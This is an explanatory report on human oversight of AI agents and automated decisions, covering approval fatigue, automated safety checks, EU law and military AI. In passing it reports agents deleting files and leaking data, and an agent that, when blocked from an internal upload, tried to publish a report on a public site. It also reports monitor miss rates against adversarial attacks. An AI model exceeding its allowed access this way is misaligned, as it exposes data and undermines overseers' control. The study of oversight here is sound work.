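The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Together, these figures imply that the number of changes with a written human review grew by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer went on commenting on about three changes a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have kept up roughly the same amount of detailed review while the code outgrew it. (Some silent approvals may also have followed a careful reading.)

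The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure can miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company also had an unlimited AI budget and many new projects, so other companies may not see the same rise in output.

The work of people who run many agents at once may get even less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For people operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Part of that gap predates the agents, because the rate for fleet operators was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of AI.

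### Does supervising agents wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem is worse than a shortage of reviewers. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has six steps, with different kinds of support:

| Step | Support | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do costly or irreversible things that testing won't fully predict, so a person must supervise them while they work | Agents have deleted files and leaked data | The failures are observed; the need for a person is inferred |
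| Supervision demands more attention than people can give, because they must pursue their own goal, approve steps and follow long logs | Developers' accounts and research on attention | Partly measured, mostly outside agent use |
| Current products do little to help | A review of products and makers' guidance | A judgement |
| Long use of automation weakens attention, critical thinking and skill | Studies of other tools, including writing assistants | Measured, with mixed results |
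| Supervising agents therefore makes people worse at supervising them | The earlier steps | Inferred |
| If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents will learn to produce plans that tired people accept | Research on models that flatter users | Inferred |

The argument combines two kinds of decline. One is *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. A break might cure it. The other is a loss of skill over months or years.

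Anthropic's August 2026 announcement includes a direct measurement of attention. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on code with an agent that asked permission for its actions. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real request, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

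This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. About five in six missed the command even early on, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation, and most were probably not reading the requests closely to begin with.

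The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents, but the colonoscopy studies suggest temporary dependence more than permanent loss. A better test would follow people who supervise agents for a year or more and count how many planted errors they catch. The last step, about training, is plausible because people prefer model answers that match their own views, but it is still a prediction.

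Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures partly support the objection, since experienced users supervise agents differently, but the figures don't show that these users catch more errors.

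Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that reading an explanation takes attention, and that no interface can reduce the number of hours in a reviewer's shift.

Others expect oversight to become unnecessary once developers can make agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on users' preferences relies on the same judgements from tired users. Their reply is convincing against training on approvals but less so against automated checks, which don't depend on the user being alert.

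### Remedies that save attention

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and choose them better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent limits within which it may act freely, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before showing the person all the changes together. The developer might then approve the database change once instead of approving forty harmless commands. But if fewer requests only made her as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, she would still miss five out of six dangerous commands. The request also has to be easy to judge, and "This will change 12,400 incomes", with ten examples before and after, is easier than a line of code.

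A supervisor could also agree a plan with the agent in advance. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, but only 3 per cent of requests for a single action. They evidently think harder about plans, although they may reject many for reasons of taste rather than danger. A plan can't cover what an agent improvises when a step fails. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

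Making actions reversible protects the bank even when nobody is paying attention. The agent can correct the incomes in a copy of the database, and the bank can keep the original until someone has checked the result. If the agent makes a mistake, the bank loses an hour's work instead of thousands of customers' records. A *sandbox* contains an agent by isolating its tools from everything else. Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The bank cannot take back a letter it has sent or data it has leaked, so it should reserve approvals for irreversible steps like these.

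The fourth remedy is to have software check each action. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. Its automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment and missed 116, of which the testers caught only six. Asking a person to approve every command as well would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent, but with a great many interruptions.

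These results come from Anthropic, which makes the check and did not report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same experiment. In a separate test, the improved check still missed 7 per cent of attacks designed to defeat it. It also looks for dangerous actions, not a wrong answer to the weekly-pay problem. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The case for automated checks is that they leave the developer more time for the goal, the plan and the finished work, where she has knowledge that the software lacks.

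The bank can check whether she uses that time well by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", in the agent's work. If she misses several, she may need a break, different work or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the results against her.

### What a better interface could not fix

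The testers worked in an artificial setting, whereas *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied people who supervised an AI as part of their normal job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months reviewing anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, explaining how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference.

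In the ninth week the researchers made six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued it because they could pick more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It gave them a sense of community |
| Comments on the quality of their feedback | Tutors found these useful but wanted them more often |
| A revision of the assistant based on their feedback | The purpose of the work became clearer, but tutors wanted continuing improvements |
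| A way to save conversations for later | Tutors had little need for it, though one used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Tutors could correct mistakes more directly, but students could not reply |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their ability to master the task higher. But they had used the new features for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

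The course team used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant only once, so most comments had no immediate effect that an interface could show. More frequent revisions would help, but the people running the course would have to decide to make them.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard for what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same thing a problem in one conversation but not in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and help them discuss it, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the assistant has to set the standard. The bank's developer would face the same difficulty if nobody had decided how much overtime counts as income, because she would have no standard for checking the agent's answer.

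## Human oversight as a legal requirement

Legislators have started to set standards for human oversight of decisions that can deprive someone of a loan, a job or a benefit. Two European Union rules show the main approaches. One restricts decisions made without human involvement, and the other lists what the people overseeing a risky AI system must be able to do.

### Decisions that no person makes

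Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A bank may still leave such a decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

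Article 22 therefore gives people two different roles. The article does not apply to a decision in which a clerk takes a real part. Where software may decide alone, a clerk must be available afterwards to handle an appeal from anyone who asks for one.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a bank could have a clerk approve 500 automated refusals an hour and argue that Article 22 does not apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

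The Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Since the score played "a determining role", and SCHUFA produced it automatically, Article 22 applied to SCHUFA as well. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the article's exceptions, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one.

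The result depends on the factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose 200 of a bank's applicants have low scores from an outside agency. A clerk who refuses 198 of them looks much like the banks in the case, whereas one who refuses 120 is evidently using other information. The Court set no percentage, and a high refusal rate is ambiguous because a clerk who read every file carefully might also refuse 198 if the score was very accurate. To distinguish that clerk from one who simply followed the score, a court would need to know what each clerk read and how long they took.

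The court did not have to decide what happens when a bank calculates the score itself and a clerk approves the result. But the judgment makes it riskier for the bank to rely on a clerk's nominal approval as a defence, because a court may look at what actually determined the outcome.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the developer, either builds in the necessary measures or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do five things:

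| Requirement | What it might mean at the loan desk |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The clerk knows that it misjudges seasonal income, and can see when refusals suddenly rise |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept its estimates unchecked |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that "8 per cent" is the chance of default, not the share of the loan at risk |
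| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it at all | She can turn a refusal into a loan |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt it without leaving payments half made |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the people overseeing a system to understand it and have the power to intervene, so having a person present is not enough. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

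Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. Its detailed list covers what overseers are enabled to do, though the phrase "effectively overseen" might come to mean that oversight has to produce results. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance rules in general barely address whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. A bank that gives a clerk seven seconds to review each file will probably cause more automation bias than a developer who writes a poor manual. An inspector can check whether the clerk attended a training session, but not whether she remains aware of the bias while she works. Awareness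 may not help much, since 20 hours of AI training did not stop physicians from following wrong advice. Article 26 partly makes up for the Act's focus on providers by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for credit scoring on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before then. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the responsible authorities. The standards will set out how providers can comply,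 according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

The postponement also affects systems that come into use before the new dates. The Act will cover them only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs loan software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

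### The case for requiring a person

The usual argument for these rules has three premises: a person can detect the machine's errors, has the authority to change the outcome, and can be held responsible for it. If all three are true, requiring human oversight should reduce wrong decisions and leave someone responsible for those that remain.

Legislators can fairly easily give a clerk the authority to reverse an automated refusal, but they cannot make her good at spotting errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them.

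Later experiments mostly support him. Physicians often went along with an AI that was always wrong, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. But people do better when they know the task well or can check an answer quickly, so the same rule may work only in some settings.

Green also objects that oversight rules can make matters worse by legitimising poor systems. An agency that would otherwise struggle to defend a bad algorithm can point to the official who reviews each decision. The public then feels safer than it should, and the agency and its supplier can avoid responsibility for the harm. This is plausible, but it depends on what agencies would do without the rule. The Australian government ran Robodebt for years after removing the officers who used to check each case, so agencies can adopt bad systems even without a reviewer to point to.

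Green proposes replacing these rules with oversight by institutions, in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process.

Suppose the bank faced the same demand for evidence. It has the clerk review 1,000 old applications at her normal speed, with the software's decisions attached. The software is wrong about 100 of them. She corrects 20 of these errors but also overturns 30 correct decisions, so the total rises to 110 errors. The bank's oversight would fail Green's test even if it met every requirement in the table above.

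This is the better approach to errors, but a single trial is not enough. The clerk's attention may decline over the following months, so the bank would have to repeat the test with planted errors. It would also have to test clerks working without the software. If they make 200 errors in 1,000 applications, the failure of oversight is no reason to stop using the software. Public approval is harder to apply to a private bank, because no elected body decides which software it may buy, but a financial regulator could review the evidence instead.

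### Dignity and appeal

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Green himself describes some, including respect for people's dignity, due process and attention to individual circumstances. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to put her case to a person who can understand it, even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

An appeal also avoids much of the difficulty that Green identified. The applicant tells the reviewer which decision to check, so he does not have to find a rare error among hundreds of sound decisions. She may also give him information the software never had, such as a letter from the hotel confirming that it will employ her again in May. But appeals help only the people who make them. If the software wrongly refuses 60 applicants and six appeal, even a perfect reviewer leaves 54 wrong refusals in place.

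Dignity justifies only some kinds of human involvement. A reviewer who listens kindly but cannot change the result offers the applicant very little. A clerk who approves 500 decisions an hour never speaks to an applicant, so a bank cannot defend her role by appealing to dignity. Protecting applicants' dignity requires a reviewer with fewer cases, more time and the power to reverse a refusal. The bank can test whether this review works by measuring how many applicants know they can appeal, how long they wait and how often the reviewer changes the outcome.

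### The moral crumple zone

It is fair to hold a person responsible for an error only if she had a reasonable chance of preventing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

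Green applies the idea to a wrongful arrest in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photo. The report on the match carried a warning that it was only a lead, not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed his photo, among others, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video, and she picked him out. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy investigative work.

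The chief had a point, because the detectives could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft. They had far more control than a driver who gets two seconds' warning of a crash. But blaming the detectives alone ignores other people's decisions to allow searches with blurry images and to count a line-up of this kind as confirmation.

The human check was also weaker than it looked, because it counted the same evidence twice. The software had searched for someone who resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then confirmed that Williams did. A rule like the one in Article 14, which requires two people to confirm a match, would not solve this if both looked at the same image.

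A bank can avoid creating a crumple zone by blaming people in proportion to the control they had. If the screen shows the clerk only a summary and she misses an altered payslip, the manager who chose that screen should answer for the mistake instead of her. If she had the payslip and ten minutes to read it, she bears more of the responsibility.

### Humanwashing

Companies can also use a nominal overseer to reassure customers. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They accuse writers and companies of using "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does or whether it helps.

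They think the law has encouraged this. Some GDPR rights apply only to solely automated decisions, and the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore gain by describing a person as involved. They overstate the effect on the right of access, because people can ask for their personal data however a company makes its decisions. Adding a person might let a company avoid the duty to explain the logic of an automated decision, but the SCHUFA judgment has made even that less certain.

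When a system is described with the phrase, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person takes part in training the system or in its decisions. If she takes part in its decisions, they suggest asking what effect she has and what the evidence is. If she has no evident effect, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing. FedScoop describes the same problem in government, where a reviewer may satisfy a requirement on paper but lack the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system.

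The questions are good, but the answer "no evident effect" covers two kinds of company. Some have tested their reviewers, found that they make no difference and advertise them anyway, which knowingly misleads customers. Others have never checked, so they are making a claim they can't support. Wilson and colleagues do not estimate how common either kind is, though they plan surveys and observation of people who do this work.

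They would also like people to use the loop metaphor much less, because a decision system has no return path like the one in a robot's control circuit. This overstates the difference, since news of defaults does come back to a loan desk and changes later decisions. A simpler remedy is for companies to add the missing facts. A customer or regulator can check a claim such as "A clerk spends six minutes on each proposed refusal and reverses 4 per cent of them", and the company could also report the share of planted errors she catches.

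### Military decisions

In debates about weapons, the usual demand is for *meaningful human control*. Roughly, this means that whoever authorises an attack should know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge it, have the time and means to stop it, and be answerable for it. Green notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. For example, one commander might approve 100 targets in an hour, with an average of 36 seconds for each, while another might approve an area and a two-hour period within which the weapon selects its own targets. Both have some control, but supporters of the principle can disagree about whether either has enough.

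The United States and China have recently discussed a looser commitment. On 20 November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement to CNBC. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

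The first statement covers every military decision, but a person could be "involved" by approving a strike, watching it or having written the rules months earlier. The second rules out full autonomy only for "major" actions, and it is unclear whether a drone attack on a single vehicle would count.

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks between Trump and Xi contained their agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. China's account had only a broader line about keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The two countries had also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at an international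 summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

An earlier understanding, from 2024, was narrower and clearer. Presidents Biden and Xi each declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* stresses that this was not a formal agreement either, and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. But it named one decision, so each government could tell what it covered. Under the 2026 understanding, both could say they had kept their word while building weapons that choose and attack targets with a person only watching.
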